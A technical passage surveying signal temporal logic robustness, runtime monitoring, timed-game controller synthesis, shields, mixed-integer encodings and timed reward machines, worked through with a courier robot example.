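The guarantee holds only if the value of each inequality measures a real distance from the limit. Rewriting 1 − d ≥ 0 as 2 − 2d ≥ 0 doubles the robustness without changing the meaning or making the run any safer. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this by defining the basic value as the distance from the current state to the edge of the permitted set. If an inequality f(x) ≥ 0 uses some other function f, the robustness limits the error in f(x), and the engineer has to work out how large an error in x that allows.

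The true margin can be larger than the robustness. In one of their examples, restated for a corridor, camera A covers positions from −1 to 2 metres, camera B covers positions from −2 to 1, and at least one camera must always see the robot. A robot at position 0 is 1 metre inside each camera's range, so the robustness, which is the larger of these two margins, is 1. But the robot could move almost 2 metres either way before both cameras lost it. In a more extreme example, A covers everything from 0 upwards and B everything from 0 downwards. The robustness at position 0 is then 0, even though at least one camera sees the robot wherever it goes.

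The rule for "or" scores each camera separately, so the result doesn't reflect that one takes over where the other stops. "Eventually" and "until" can cause the same underestimate, because both are scored at the best single moment. The robustness of a satisfied formula is exact if the formula contains only "and", "always" and basic propositions or their negations. The courier's battery requirement is of this kind, so a robustness of 5 means that the requirement would still hold if the recorded charge were almost 5 percentage points too high throughout, but not if it were more than 5 points too high. For every other formula, the score is a safe lower limit on the margin, but a low score doesn't show that the run came close to a violation.

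### Scoring a finished run

Offline monitoring starts after the run ends, when the whole signal is available. The program evaluates the formula from the inside out, as in the table for the bay, computing a signal of values for each part before the part that contains it. It also needs a rule for formulas that refer to times after the recording ends. In Maler and Ničković's version, an "until" or "eventually" must come true before the recording ends, so a robot whose log stops before the delivery counts as having failed to deliver.

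The timed operators take most of the computation, since each needs the lowest or highest value in a window that slides along the signal. Searching every window from scratch takes longer as the windows grow. In 2013, Donzé, Ferrère and Maler published an offline algorithm that avoids this with a method by Lemire, for signals with straight lines between samples. As Deshmukh and colleagues explain it, the algorithm keeps only the values that could still become a minimum. When a new value arrives, the algorithm discards every earlier value that is at least as large, because the new one will stay in the window longer.

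In the bay example, the program has read minutes 2 to 5 and is keeping −1, 0.4 and 0.5. It has discarded the 0.6 from minute 4 because the 0.5 from minute 5 is smaller and more recent. At minute 6 it reads 0.3 and discards 0.4 and 0.5 for the same reason. It also discards −1, because minute 2 is no longer in the window. Only 0.3 is left, so it is the minimum. The program adds each value to the list once and removes it at most once, so the total work is proportional to the number of samples, regardless of the window's length. A timed "until" takes more steps, but a program can rewrite it as an untimed "until" combined with timed versions of "always" and "eventually".

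A program can use the same method while the system runs, but with a delay. For the visit to the bay, it can report the score for time 0 at minute 8, since the last permitted start is at minute 5 and the stay takes 3 minutes. *MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring library that offers this mode and tests it on a simulated incubator for growing tempeh. The formula requires the temperature to recover within 6 minutes whenever it falls to its lower limit. In a simulation of someone opening the lid, the temperature stayed low for too long and the score became negative.

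### Scoring an unfinished run

Waiting for the full score is a problem if an operator needs to intervene, or if each simulation takes hours and an engineer wants to stop the failed ones early. Online monitoring gives an unfinished run an interval that contains every score it could still get, from the score if the rest of the run goes as badly as possible to the score if it goes as well as possible.

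Deshmukh and colleagues compute the interval with the same rules as they use for robustness. They treat a sample that has arrived as an interval with a single value, and one that has not arrived as the full range that the quantity can take. The program then applies each minimum and maximum to the lower and upper ends of the intervals separately.

Suppose the building is small enough that the robot is never more than 50 metres from the bay, so 1 − d always lies between −49 and 1. For the visit to the bay, the interval develops as follows:

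| Samples received up to minute | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −49 | 1 |
| 3 | −5 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At minute 3 the first window is complete, with a minimum of −5. Since F takes the score of the best window, the final score cannot be lower than −5. At minute 5 the highest possible score drops to 0.5, because all the windows that could still succeed include minute 5. At minute 6 the window that began at minute 3 is complete, with a minimum of 0.3 at minute 6. The two later windows also include minute 6, so they can't score higher, and the score is final 2 minutes before the last sample that the formula refers to.

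A run has certainly satisfied the formula once the lower end of the score's range is positive, and certainly violated it once the upper end is negative. Until then, the correct verdict is "unknown". *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) includes this verdict alongside true and false. Some earlier monitors forecast the rest of the run and reported a single score. Deshmukh and colleagues object that no one can formally trust such a score while data are missing.

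How early the verdict comes depends on the formula. For G[0,24] (b ≥ 20), a single reading of 18% lowers the upper end of the interval to −2, which shows that the formula is violated. A run that keeps its charge high can't be confirmed until minute 24, because the battery could fail in the last minute. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use these intervals while a learning agent acts. They report that formulas covering a whole episode reveal little before it ends, and they prefer short formulas for guiding the agent.

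Deshmukh and colleagues tested their algorithm on industrial car models and on an automatic grader for an online course. In most experiments, stopping each simulation as soon as the verdict was certain saved 10–20% of the simulation time, and the monitoring added less than 1%.

But intervals cost much more to compute than plain scores. Thomsen and colleagues measured the time per sample on a laptop, using a signal with one sample per second:

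| Formula | Plain score, with delay | Interval | Early yes-or-no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 1,000 seconds, whenever x exceeds 0.5, it falls below 0 within 100 seconds | 0.29 microseconds | 469 microseconds | 0.27 microseconds |
| x stays below 0.5 until it falls below 0, within 1,000 seconds | 4.4 microseconds | 2,730 microseconds | 1.1 microseconds |

Lemire's method helps less with intervals, because many of them overlap and neither of two overlapping intervals can replace the other. The measured time to process an interval grew in proportion to the window length for "always" and with the square of that length for "until". The slowest case takes under 3 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a courier that reports once a second but too slow for a motor controller that reports a thousand times a second. An engineer who needs only an alarm can use the yes-or-no mode, which stops evaluating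 as soon as the answer is certain and does not compute a margin.

Operators without a time limit need separate treatment, since the program would otherwise have to store an ever longer history. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that a fixed amount of memory is enough for several common patterns. For G (b ≥ 20), the program only has to store the lowest charge so far. For G F (d ≤ 1), "the robot returns to the bay again and again", it needs no memory, because the score of the run up to now is the latest value of 1 − d. This score is easy to compute but uninformative, since a robot at the bay gets a good score even on its first visit. Thomsen and colleagues leave operators without a time limit out of their library and advise users to choose a large enough limit, such as 24 minutes for the courier.

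### Robustness in time

The margin described so far concerns errors in measured values, not in timing. Suppose the robot must come within 1 metre of a door within 10 minutes. One robot is 1 metre away at minute 9.9 and touches the door at minute 10. Its robustness is 1, the highest possible value, although a delay of 7 seconds would have made it fail. Another robot arrives at minute 2 and waits 0.99 metres from the door. Its robustness is only 0.01, but it could have arrived almost 8 minutes later and still succeeded.

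Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, introduced a second measure, robustness in time, which is how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. A program can compute it with the same minimum and maximum rules but a different starting value for each inequality. That value is positive if the inequality is true at time t and negative if it is false. Its size is the time since the inequality's truth value last changed when measuring tolerance to delays, and the time until the next change when measuring tolerance to events that come too early.

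In the bay example with straight lines, the robot comes within 1 metre at minute 2.71 and leaves at minute 6.23, so it stays for 3.52 minutes. At each moment of the stay, the value is the time since the robot arrived, so the lowest value in any 3-minute window inside the stay is at the window's start. The latest such window starts at minute 3.23, so the robustness in time against delays is 3.23 − 2.71 = 0.52 minutes.

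As before, this is a safe lower limit. If everything happened 2 minutes later, the original windows would fail, but a later window would succeed. The whole visit can shift by up to 2.29 minutes, which would make it start at minute 5, the last permitted moment.

When several signals are involved, it matters whether they shift in time together. Verhagen, in *Robustness Metrics for Motion Planning and Control with STL Specifications*, gives the example of two robots that must be close enough to hand over a product at some time between 12 and 15 seconds. Suppose both are at the meeting point from second 11 to second 16. If they are equally late, they can be up to 4 seconds late and still meet in time. But if one is late and the other leaves early, they can miss each other once each is off by more than 2.5 seconds. Verhagen's "asynchronous" time robustness covers this case by giving each robot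 its own shift.

Temporal robustness was defined in 2010, but *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) reports that no one had since analysed its properties or used it to design controllers. In *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, Schön and Lindemann (2026) measure errors in value and in time together but treat them as separate objectives. This seems right for a robot, since there is no natural way to convert a delay in hours into a distance in metres.

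### Weaknesses of the minimum-based score

Robustness depends only on one decisive moment in the run. Suppose one courier keeps its charge near 80% apart from a single dip to 18%, while another spends 20 minutes at 18.5% and also touches 18% once. Both have a robustness of −2. This is reasonable for a safety margin, because a robot can shut down in a lift even if its average charge was high, and the guarantee about measurement errors would not hold for an average.

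The same property is a drawback when the score has to guide improvement. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways it leaves a learning agent without guidance. If a task has several parts, the score reflects only the part that currently decides it, so progress on any other part doesn't change it. Once the agent has broken a safety rule, nothing it does later can raise the score again. They add a reward for progress on every part and a penalty for each further step spent in violation. Another remedy is to replace the minimum with a smooth approximation in which every moment has some influence, which is also useful for computing controllers. Both remedies lose some of the score's original meaning, so it's sensible to train with the modified score and report the original.

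Another problem is that averaging robustness over many runs can favor a policy that often violates the formula. Suppose policy A always achieves a robustness of 0.2, while policy B achieves 1 in 60% of runs and −0.5, a violation, in the other 40%. B has the higher average, 0.4. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximize the probability of satisfying the formula and use average robustness only as an additional measure.

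Robustness also compares quantities that have no common scale. If the courier's visit has a margin of 0.3 metres and its lowest charge is 25%, a margin of 5, the combined requirement has the smaller value, 0.3, as its robustness. If the designer records distances in centimetres, the margins become 30 and 5, and the robustness is 5. The verdict stays the same, but the battery now has the smaller margin, so an optimizer would work on the battery instead of the visit. Fainekos and Pappas assume a single measure of distance between states, which leaves the designer to choose one.

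Dividing each value by a scale solves the problem if the designer has a reason for choosing that scale. Typical measurement error is a good choice. With errors of 0.1 metres and 2 percentage points, the two margins become 3 and 2.5. The battery is the weaker part, and the score of 2.5 means that every reading could be wrong by almost 2.5 times its typical error without changing the verdict.

STL also has no direct way to state totals or averages. Its inequalities apply to values at single moments, and its operators only express whether a condition holds at some moment or at all of them. It therefore can't directly express the relaxed disinfecting rule, which requires 3 minutes in the bay over any number of visits. The usual solution is to compute the total outside the logic and pass it in as another signal. If T(t) is the time spent in the bay up to time t, the rule is F (T ≥ 3). A monitor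 can compute T with almost no extra work, but in a proof about a model, T is a stopwatch, and stopwatches make questions about timed automata undecidable in general.

### Scoring one run and proving all of them

Scoring a recorded run takes little computation because all the samples are already available. The program evaluates a finite formula in a few passes over a finite list of samples. In Maler and Ničković's field, circuit design, simulating a few nanoseconds of a complex circuit can take hours or days, so the time needed to check the result hardly matters.

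A proof has to cover every run the system could produce, from every starting state and under every disturbance. Fainekos and Pappas note that this verification problem is undecidable for most continuous and hybrid systems, and that engineers still rely mainly on systematic testing. As with stopwatches, the problem is undecidable because such a system can store a counter in a real number. Monitoring can find faults in the runs it checks, but it can't show that the other runs have none.

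Robustness can narrow this gap. Suppose a simulated visit has a robustness of 0.3 metres, and an analysis of the robot's motion shows that every run starting within 10 centimetres of the simulated start stays within 0.2 metres of the simulated path. All those runs then satisfy the formula, because they deviate by less than the 0.3-metre margin. With this method, which Fainekos and Pappas describe, a finite number of simulations can sometimes cover all permitted starting states. Proving the 0.2-metre limit is the difficult part, and it requires a reliable model.

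The score can also direct a search for failures. A tester varies the starting charge, the parcel's weight or the traffic in the corridors, and an optimization program looks for the combination with the lowest robustness. The program can use a fall in robustness from 0.3 to 0.1 to choose which direction to try next, whereas a yes-or-no verdict would be "yes" for both runs. A run with a negative score gives the tester a concrete failure to investigate, but a failure may still exist even if the search finds none.

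## How is a controller computed from a timed specification when a model is known?

If an engineer has a model of the robot and its environment, a program can compute a controller that meets the specification. When the requirements concern only events and their times, the program can treat the task as a game between the robot and its environment. When they also concern distances, speeds or charge, it usually solves an optimization problem over a sampled signal.

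### Timed games

In a timed game, the controller decides when to take some of a timed automaton's actions, and the environment decides when to take the rest. In *An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers*, Cassez, Larsen and colleagues treat the environment as an adversary because a controller should be correct however the environment behaves. This applies even when the environment is not hostile, as with corridor traffic that may delay the courier. A strategy specifies, for each location and clock reading, whether the controller acts or waits. It is winning if every run that can result from it meets the requirement.

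Suppose the courier robot has just collected the parcel. Clock x measures the time since collection, and clock y resets whenever the robot starts a drive or enters the bay. The drive to the bay takes 1 to 2 minutes, and the drive to the customer takes 2 to 4. The robot chooses when to set off and when to leave the bay, and the environment determines how long each drive lasts.

Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis, in *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems*, showed in 1995 how to compute a winning strategy backwards from the goal. The program starts with the goal states, adds every state from which the controller can force the run into the current set with one more move, and repeats this until nothing changes. For the courier it finds these winning states:

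| Location | Winning clock values | Why |
|---|---|---|
| driving to the customer | x − y ≤ 6 | if the robot set off by minute 6, the slowest drive ends at minute 10 |
| in the bay | x − y ≤ 3 and x ≤ 6 | if it entered by minute 3, it can complete its 3 minutes and leave by minute 6 |
| driving to the bay | x − y ≤ 1 | if it set off by minute 1, it arrives by minute 3 |
| at the pick-up point | x ≤ 1 | it can still set off by minute 1 |

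The robot can therefore wait at the pick-up point for up to a minute. A planner that could also choose how long each drive takes, as in the quarry plans, would let the robot enter the bay as late as minute 5. The delivery would then be late whenever the last drive took more than 2 minutes.

"One more move" needs a careful definition because the players do not take turns. A state joins the set if the controller can choose a delay t and an action that meet two conditions:

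- If the environment does nothing, waiting for t and then acting leads into the current set.
- If the environment acts first, at any moment up to t, its action also leads into the current set.

Waiting can be the best move. In an example from Maler and colleagues, with numbers added for illustration, a runner takes 5 seconds to reach a junction, 4 more to reach either of two bridges and 3 to cross. Her opponent must block one bridge within 8 seconds of the start. If she leaves the junction as soon as she arrives, the opponent can block the bridge she has chosen. If she waits there until 8 seconds after the start, she knows which bridge is open and finishes at 15 seconds.

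The computation always ends because it produces only sets described by constants no larger than those in the automaton. There are finitely many such sets, and each round can only add states. Maler and colleagues work directly on sets of clock values, such as zones, whereas an earlier method first built the whole region automaton.

Deciding whether a winning strategy exists is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* cites this result for reaching a goal, and *Control and Synthesis of Non-Interferent Timed Systems* (2012) cites it for avoiding bad states. Every algorithm for these games therefore takes exponential time in the worst case. Nobody has proved the same for ordinary reachability in timed automata, which is PSPACE-complete.

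The tool Uppaal Tiga solves timed games with zones, using an algorithm by Cassez and others that builds the game during the search. Its strategies require the controller to act as soon as a winning action is available, which is impossible when there is no first such moment. *Controller Synthesis for Parametric Timed Games* (2025) gives a game in which an action wins at any time after 1 and up to 2, and there is no first moment after 1. A courier with the guard y > 3 instead of y ≥ 3 would have the same problem in the bay. A related tool, Uppaal Stratego, can use simulated runs to learn which of the moves that a winning strategy permits have the lowest cost.

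### Shields for deadlines

To avoid bad states, the program starts with all states except "failed" and removes those from which the environment can force a failure. In *Controller Synthesis for Timed Automata*, Asarin, Maler and colleagues keep every safe choice in each remaining state instead of selecting one. *Control and Synthesis of Non-Interferent Timed Systems* adds that a timed automaton can represent this most permissive controller, and that any reasonable controller that chooses only from the options it allows also avoids the bad states.

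A shield applies the same idea at run time by checking each action an agent proposes and replacing any that could lead to a violation. The agent can therefore be a learned policy with no guarantees. For the courier's delivery deadline, the game enters "failed" if x exceeds 10 before delivery. As long as time keeps passing, a run that never enters "failed" must deliver by minute 10. Asarin and colleagues therefore require every loop in the automaton to take a minimum amount of time, so that neither player can win by preventing time from passing.

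Suppose that half a minute after collection, the agent proposes a 2-minute detour to a wall socket. The shield blocks the detour because the agent would return to the pick-up point at minute 2.5, when on-time delivery is no longer certain. It does so even though the agent has not missed any deadline and might still deliver on time if the corridors are clear.

The shield also has to limit how long the agent waits. It lets the agent wait until x = 1 and then makes the robot set off. A shield that could only veto actions would not ensure that the deadline is met, because the agent could miss it by doing nothing.

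The guarantee holds only if the drives stay within their bounds. If a closed corridor makes the drive to the bay take 4 minutes, the robot enters at minute 4 at the earliest, and no choice is certain to succeed. Delivery is still possible if the last drive takes at most 3 minutes, so the designer should give the shield a fallback for such states. Raising the bound in the model to 4 minutes doesn't help, because the slowest trip would then take 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 minutes and no strategy could guarantee the deadline.

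Commands may also take effect late. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* describes a box that passes four stations on a conveyor and spends 8 to 10 seconds at each. A piston must kick the box while it is at the fourth station, and the controller has two kick commands, one that takes effect after 13 seconds and one after 22. When the box reaches the second station, it is certain to be at the fourth between 20 and 24 seconds later, so the controller gives the 22-second command immediately. If the box can spend 6 to 10 seconds at each station, no strategy works. The paper proves that games with delayed commands are undecidable if any number of commands can be pending. With a limit on that number, an algorithm can reduce them to ordinary timed games in doubly exponential time.

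### Starting from a formula

An engineer might prefer to give the program an MTL or MITL formula and a list of controllable events, and ask for a controller that enforces the formula. This problem is undecidable in general, even for MITL.

Automata for such formulas often have to guess, for example, which later return will satisfy the requirement for a departure. This is a difficulty in a game because the right guess may depend on what the environment does later. The controller may also need any number of clocks, so a search would have to consider an unlimited number of controllers.

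Three kinds of restriction restore decidability:

- **Limited clocks and constants.** *Timed games and deterministic separability* (2020) defines versions of the problem in which the controller has at most k clocks and compares them with constants up to m. With no clocks, the problem is the same as untimed synthesis, which is decidable. It remains decidable for any fixed k and m, but a negative answer then shows only that no controller within those limits works.
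- **Deterministic specifications.** The courier's automaton has only one run on each timed word. The program can combine it with a model of the robot and solve the product as a timed game.
- **Whole-number times.** If all events happen at ticks of a fixed clock, the game has finitely many states.

For most robot tasks the deterministic automaton is the practical choice, since their deadlines and minimum stays rarely need a nondeterministic one.

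### A visit to the bay as an optimization problem

Because a clock can't represent the robot's distance from the bay, the alternative is to sample time and use a solver to compute the robot's movements at every sample. The constraints include the equations of motion, the speed limits and the STL formula, and the objective may be to save energy or to maximize robustness. Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, develop an encoding they first presented in 2014.

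Take F[0,5] G[0,3] (1 − d ≥ 0) again, which requires the robot to begin a 3-minute stay within 1 metre of the bay at some time in the next 5 minutes. With one sample a minute, the formula covers the nine samples from minute 0 to minute 8. For each sample t, the program adds a binary variable zₜ, which can be only 0 or 1, and two constraints:

1 − dₜ ≤ 50zₜ − ε

dₜ − 1 ≤ 50(1 − zₜ) − ε

Here ε is a very small positive number, and 50 is large enough because the robot is never more than 50 metres from the bay. If zₜ = 1, the second constraint requires dₜ to be below 1, and the first has no effect. If zₜ = 0, the first requires dₜ to be above 1, and the second has no effect. The binary variable zₜ therefore records whether the robot is close enough.

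For each possible start s from 0 to 5, another variable wₛ records whether the robot stays for the full 3 minutes. The program requires wₛ to be at most each of zₛ, zₛ₊₁, zₛ₊₂ and zₛ₊₃, and at least their sum minus 3. These constraints make wₛ equal to 1 if all four samples are close enough and 0 otherwise, so the solver can treat wₛ as an ordinary number between 0 and 1. The constraint w₀ + w₁ + … + w₅ ≥ 1 requires at least one complete stay.

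This encoding has nine binary variables, one per sample. The solver first solves an easier problem in which the variables can take fractional values. It then tries 0 and 1 for one variable at a time, discarding groups of combinations that cannot lead to a better plan. In the worst case, it must check all 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

The constraints must be linear, and they are if d measures distance along a corridor. In an open hall, the designer would have to replace the 1-metre circle with a polygon, and each side would add an inequality and a binary variable per sample.

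Maximizing robustness takes more binary variables, because the solver has to identify which sample gives the minimum in each window and which window start gives the largest of those minimums. This takes 30 variables, four for each of the six windows and six for the choice among them. Raman and colleagues timed both versions on a laptop with a 2.3 GHz Intel Core i7 processor and 16 GB of memory. For a formula with nested "eventually" operators over 30 steps, the solver took 0.2 seconds with the yes-or-no version and 239 seconds with the robustness version. For three simpler formulas, both versions took less than 0.14 seconds.

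Formulas that combine linear inequalities using only "and" and "always" don't need binary variables, because the solver must satisfy every condition and doesn't have to choose between them. The battery requirement is one such formula. If the model is also linear, the solver can find a plan in polynomial time.

### Fewer binary variables

*Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (Kurtz and Lin, 2022) uses binary variables only where the formula offers a choice. Setting a sample's variable to 1 forces the robot to be close to the bay at that sample, while 0 adds no constraint. The solver chooses one of the six possible starts and requires the robot to be close at that start and the next three samples. Three binary variables are enough to number the six starts. In general, a choice among N options needs log₂(N + 1) binary variables, rounded up.

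The savings depend on the sampling rate and the nesting of the formula:

| Formula and sampling | Samples | One binary per sample | Robustness version | Kurtz and Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F[0,5] G[0,3], every minute | 9 | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| F[0,5] G[0,3], every second | 481 | 481 | 54,782 | 9 |
| G[0,24] F[0,5] G[0,3], every minute | 33 | 33 | 295 | 75 |

The last formula requires the robot to keep returning to the bay. Its time limits add up to 32 minutes (24 + 5 + 3), and each of the 25 starting points needs its own choice of a later visit. Kurtz and Lin's encoding therefore uses more binary variables than the one-per-sample version. They acknowledge that this can happen when a formula has few inequalities but many nested choices.

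They compared their encoding with a standard one that uses a binary variable for each inequality at each step. The task was to plan the path of one robot in a square 15 metres wide, on a laptop with an Intel i7 processor and 32 GB of memory. These are the results for 50 time steps:

| Task | Binaries, standard | Binaries, new | Solve time, standard | Solve time, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at one of two targets, then reach a goal | 2,616 | 166 | 749 s | 13 s |
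| Reach a goal through narrow passages | 1,124 | 619 | 169 s | 158 s |
| Visit one target from each of five groups | 2,244 | 846 | over 7,500 s | 2,666 s |
| Collect keys before passing doors | 11,832 | 8,433 | over 7,500 s | 1,392 s |

With 25 steps, the standard encoding was faster on three of the four tasks. Kurtz and Lin suspect that the solver uses the extra variables to simplify the problem before it starts searching. When they switched off this simplification on the narrow-passage task, the standard encoding took over an hour and their encoding took about a minute. The number of binary variables is therefore a poor predictor of solve time for short plans. For long plans, even the better encoding can take far too long for a moving robot.

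### Replanning with a limited horizon

A plan made at the start becomes outdated if the robot slips or someone blocks a corridor. In receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, the program plans a fixed time ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the new state and plans again.

A short planning horizon can cause a missed deadline. Suppose the program plans 3 minutes ahead and minimizes energy use. After collection, the delivery deadline is 10 minutes away, so until minute 7 the lowest-energy plan is to stand still. The deadline then falls within the horizon, but only 3 minutes remain, and even the fastest trip through the bay takes 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 minutes.

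Raman and colleagues avoid this by making the horizon at least as long as the sum of the formula's nested time limits. The program also keeps the steps already taken as fixed values, so each new plan accounts for a stay in the bay that has already begun. For a rule that must hold forever, it plans twice as far ahead. If the solver finds a plan at every step, the whole run satisfies the rule, but the proof assumes exact predictions of all disturbances. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) includes a version that minimizes the worst-case cost over possible disturbances, which play the same role as the opponent in the timed game.

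Whether replanning is fast enough depends on how often the controller has to act. Raman and colleagues planned a building's heating 12 hours ahead in half-hour steps. Setting up the problem took 4.1 seconds, which they could do once in advance, and solving it took 0.15 seconds. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) concludes that the integer search takes so much computation that real-time use is restricted to small systems. In 2026, Bozkurt and colleagues still describe the choice between plans that look only a short way ahead and plans that take a lot of computation as a main problem.

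*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) splits a long formula into parts that cover separate periods and plans one part at a time. Each plan must end in a state from which the robot can still satisfy the remaining parts. For the courier, the drive to the bay would have to end by minute 3, the same limit as in the timed game. The program computes a safe subset of these states, so it may reject some that would have worked.

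### Controllers without an integer search

Several methods avoid binary variables. Kurtz and Lin describe them as sound but not complete, meaning that any plan they return satisfies the formula, but they can fail to find a plan when one exists. These methods tend to handle long horizons better than complex formulas.

The most direct approach is to improve the plan by gradient ascent on robustness. A gradient shows how the score changes when each control input changes slightly. The exact minimum reacts only to the worst sample, so programs often replace it with a smooth formula such as

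−(1/k) ln(e^(−ka₁) + e^(−ka₂) + … + e^(−kaₙ)).

For the robot's best stay in the bay, the margins were 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. With k = 10, the smooth minimum is about 0.26, compared with the true minimum of 0.3. Its gradient puts about 64% of the weight on the worst sample and 24% on the second worst. A larger k reduces the error but concentrates the weight on the worst sample again.

The matching formula for a smooth maximum gives values that are too high. If all six possible stays have a robustness of −0.05, it gives about 0.13, so a failed visit looks successful. A program should therefore check its final plan with the exact score, which takes little time. The search can also get stuck. If it starts with a route to the left of an obstacle, small changes may never lead to the better route on the right, so a failed search doesn't show that the task is impossible. Bozkurt and colleagues note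 that gradients can also vanish or grow out of control over long runs.

A control barrier function replaces long-range planning with a limit that the controller enforces at every moment. Suppose the robot starts 6 metres from the bay. The designer sets a distance limit of 7 metres that shrinks by 1.2 metres a minute, reaches 1 metre at minute 5 and stays there until minute 8. The controller chooses movements that always keep the robot closer to the bay than this limit. Each step takes only a small calculation, but the designer has already fixed the visit at minutes 5 to 8, although the formula allows an earlier one. The robot must also be able to approach at 1.2 metres a minute when necessary. Bozkurt and colleagues report that most such methods handle only parts of STL, assume linearity or need a separate computation of the states the robot can reach.

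Tube methods plan one path and use a second controller to keep the robot inside a tube around it. The plan's margin must be larger than the robot's greatest possible deviation from the path. The recorded stay has a margin of 0.3 metres, so it would be a valid plan for a robot that strays by at most 0.2 metres, but not for one that can stray by 0.4. A wide tube can therefore rule out tasks that the robot could perform, but narrowing it requires an accurate model or a very good tracking controller.

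A funnel is a tube whose width changes over time, usually narrowing towards the target. The controller corrects more strongly as the robot approaches the edge, so it can work with a less accurate model. But the correction needed may exceed what the motors can deliver, and the robot can then leave the funnel.

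## How do timed reward machines extend untimed ones?

The methods in the previous section need a model of how the robot moves or how long each drive takes. An agent without such a model has to learn by trial and error, and a reward machine can track the task as it learns. But an untimed machine that reads only events gives the same reward for a delivery 9 minutes after collection as for one after 11. Roy and colleagues add clocks so that the reward can depend on when an event happens. Their paper appeared in December 2025 and was accepted after peer review for the 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

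### Clocks, guards and two kinds of reward

A timed reward machine is a deterministic timed automaton, with clocks, guards and resets but no invariants. Like an untimed reward machine, it reads the propositions that are true after each action, and the task ends when it reaches a terminal state. It gives two kinds of reward:

- a reward for each transition, which the agent receives once when the machine takes it
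- a reward for each state, which the agent receives for every unit of time it waits there.

Both kinds of reward can also depend on the environment's state, so an agent can receive a more negative reward for waiting in a busy corridor than for waiting in the bay.

The courier's automaton becomes a timed reward machine once its transitions have rewards. The numbers here are only an illustration:

| From | Event | Guard | Reset | To | Reward |
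|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seeking | *collect* | x ≤ 14 | x | carrying | 10 |
| carrying | *enter* | none | y | in bay | 0 |
| in bay | *leave* | y ≥ 3 | none | disinfected | 20 |
| in bay | *leave* | y < 3 | none | carrying | 0 |
| disinfected | *deliver* | x ≤ 10 | none | done | 100 |
| disinfected | *deliver* | x > 10 | none | failed | 0 |

Each minute of waiting subtracts 1 from the reward. A late collection, a delivery without disinfecting or a low battery also leads to "failed". The value of a delivery drops from 100 to 0 when x passes 10, whereas with discounting alone it declined gradually as the delivery got later.

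### Waiting as an action

In Roy and colleagues' set-up, the agent chooses a pair (d, a), which means it waits for d time units and then takes action a. The action takes 1 unit, so every clock advances by d + 1. If the agent always chooses d = 0, this is the usual set-up for untimed reward machines.

Delay actions make long waits much easier to discover. Suppose the time unit is a second and the robot, which has just entered the bay, can move, pick up, put down or stand still. Without delay actions, it has to choose "stand still" 179 times in a row before it moves out to complete the 3 minutes. If it explores by choosing at random, the chance of this is (1/4)¹⁷⁹, which is effectively zero. With delays from 0 to 180 seconds, it chooses among 181 × 4 = 724 pairs of a delay and an action, and two of them (wait 179 or 180 seconds, then move) complete the 3 minutes.

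This relies on the strong assumption that the chance of reaching the next state depends on the current state and the action but not on the delay. Nothing in the modelled environment changes while the agent waits. People in the corridor stand still, and a courier that waits at a wall socket for 5 minutes has the same charge afterwards. A designer could let the outcome depend on the delay, and Q-learning would still work because it learns from sampled outcomes. But the agent would commit to the whole wait in advance, so it couldn't react if someone blocked the door halfway through.

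### How waiting changes the return

Let tᵢ be the time at which the agent makes its choice number i, starting from t₀ = 0. If it chooses a delay dᵢ, its next choice comes at tᵢ₊₁ = tᵢ + dᵢ + 1. The discounted return of a run is

G = Σ γ^(tᵢ) · (rᵢ + wᵢ),

where rᵢ is the reward for the transition and wᵢ is the total reward for waiting. If waiting earns ρ per time unit and clocks have whole-number values, then

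wᵢ = ρ(1 + γ + … + γ^(dᵢ−1)) = ρ(1 − γ^(dᵢ)) / (1 − γ).

For real-valued time, an integral replaces the sum, and the denominator becomes −ln γ.

Roy and colleagues illustrate this with two runs through four places, s₀ to s₃. Waiting costs 2 per time unit in s₀, 1 in s₁ and 4 in s₂. A single clock x runs from the start. The agent earns 5 for reaching s₁ when x > 2 and 10 for reaching s₃ when x > 5. In both runs it waits 2 units in s₀, which satisfies the first guard. To satisfy the second, it has to wait one more unit, either in s₁ or in s₂. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

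| Choice made in | Waiting in s₁ | Waiting in s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | time 0: 5 − 2(1 + 0.9) = 1.20 | time 0: 5 − 2(1 + 0.9) = 1.20 |
| s₁ | time 3: 0.9³ × (0 − 1) = −0.73 | time 3: 0 |
| s₂ | time 5: 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90 | time 4: 0.9⁴ × (10 − 4) = 3.94 |
| Return | about 6.4 | about 5.1 |

In both runs, the events are the same and the agent reaches s₃ at time 6. With real-valued time, the same delays give about 6.61 and 5.46.

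The formula discounts each reward according to when the agent chooses the action, not when the event happens, so a wait just before an action doesn't reduce the reward for that action. This is why the reward of 10 has the factor 0.9⁵ in one run and 0.9⁴ in the other, although the agent arrives at the same time in both. Without a penalty for waiting, a courier at the customer's door would earn the full 100 whether it handed over the parcel immediately or 5 minutes later, as long as it met the deadline, so only that penalty gives it a reason to hand over the parcel any sooner.

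### Learning with whole-number clocks

To learn with a timed reward machine, the agent has to know the clock values as well as the machine's state. Its full state is (s, u, v), where s is the environment's state, u is the machine's state and v gives the value of each clock. After choosing (d, a), receiving the reward R = r + w and reaching (s′, u′, v′), it updates its estimate by

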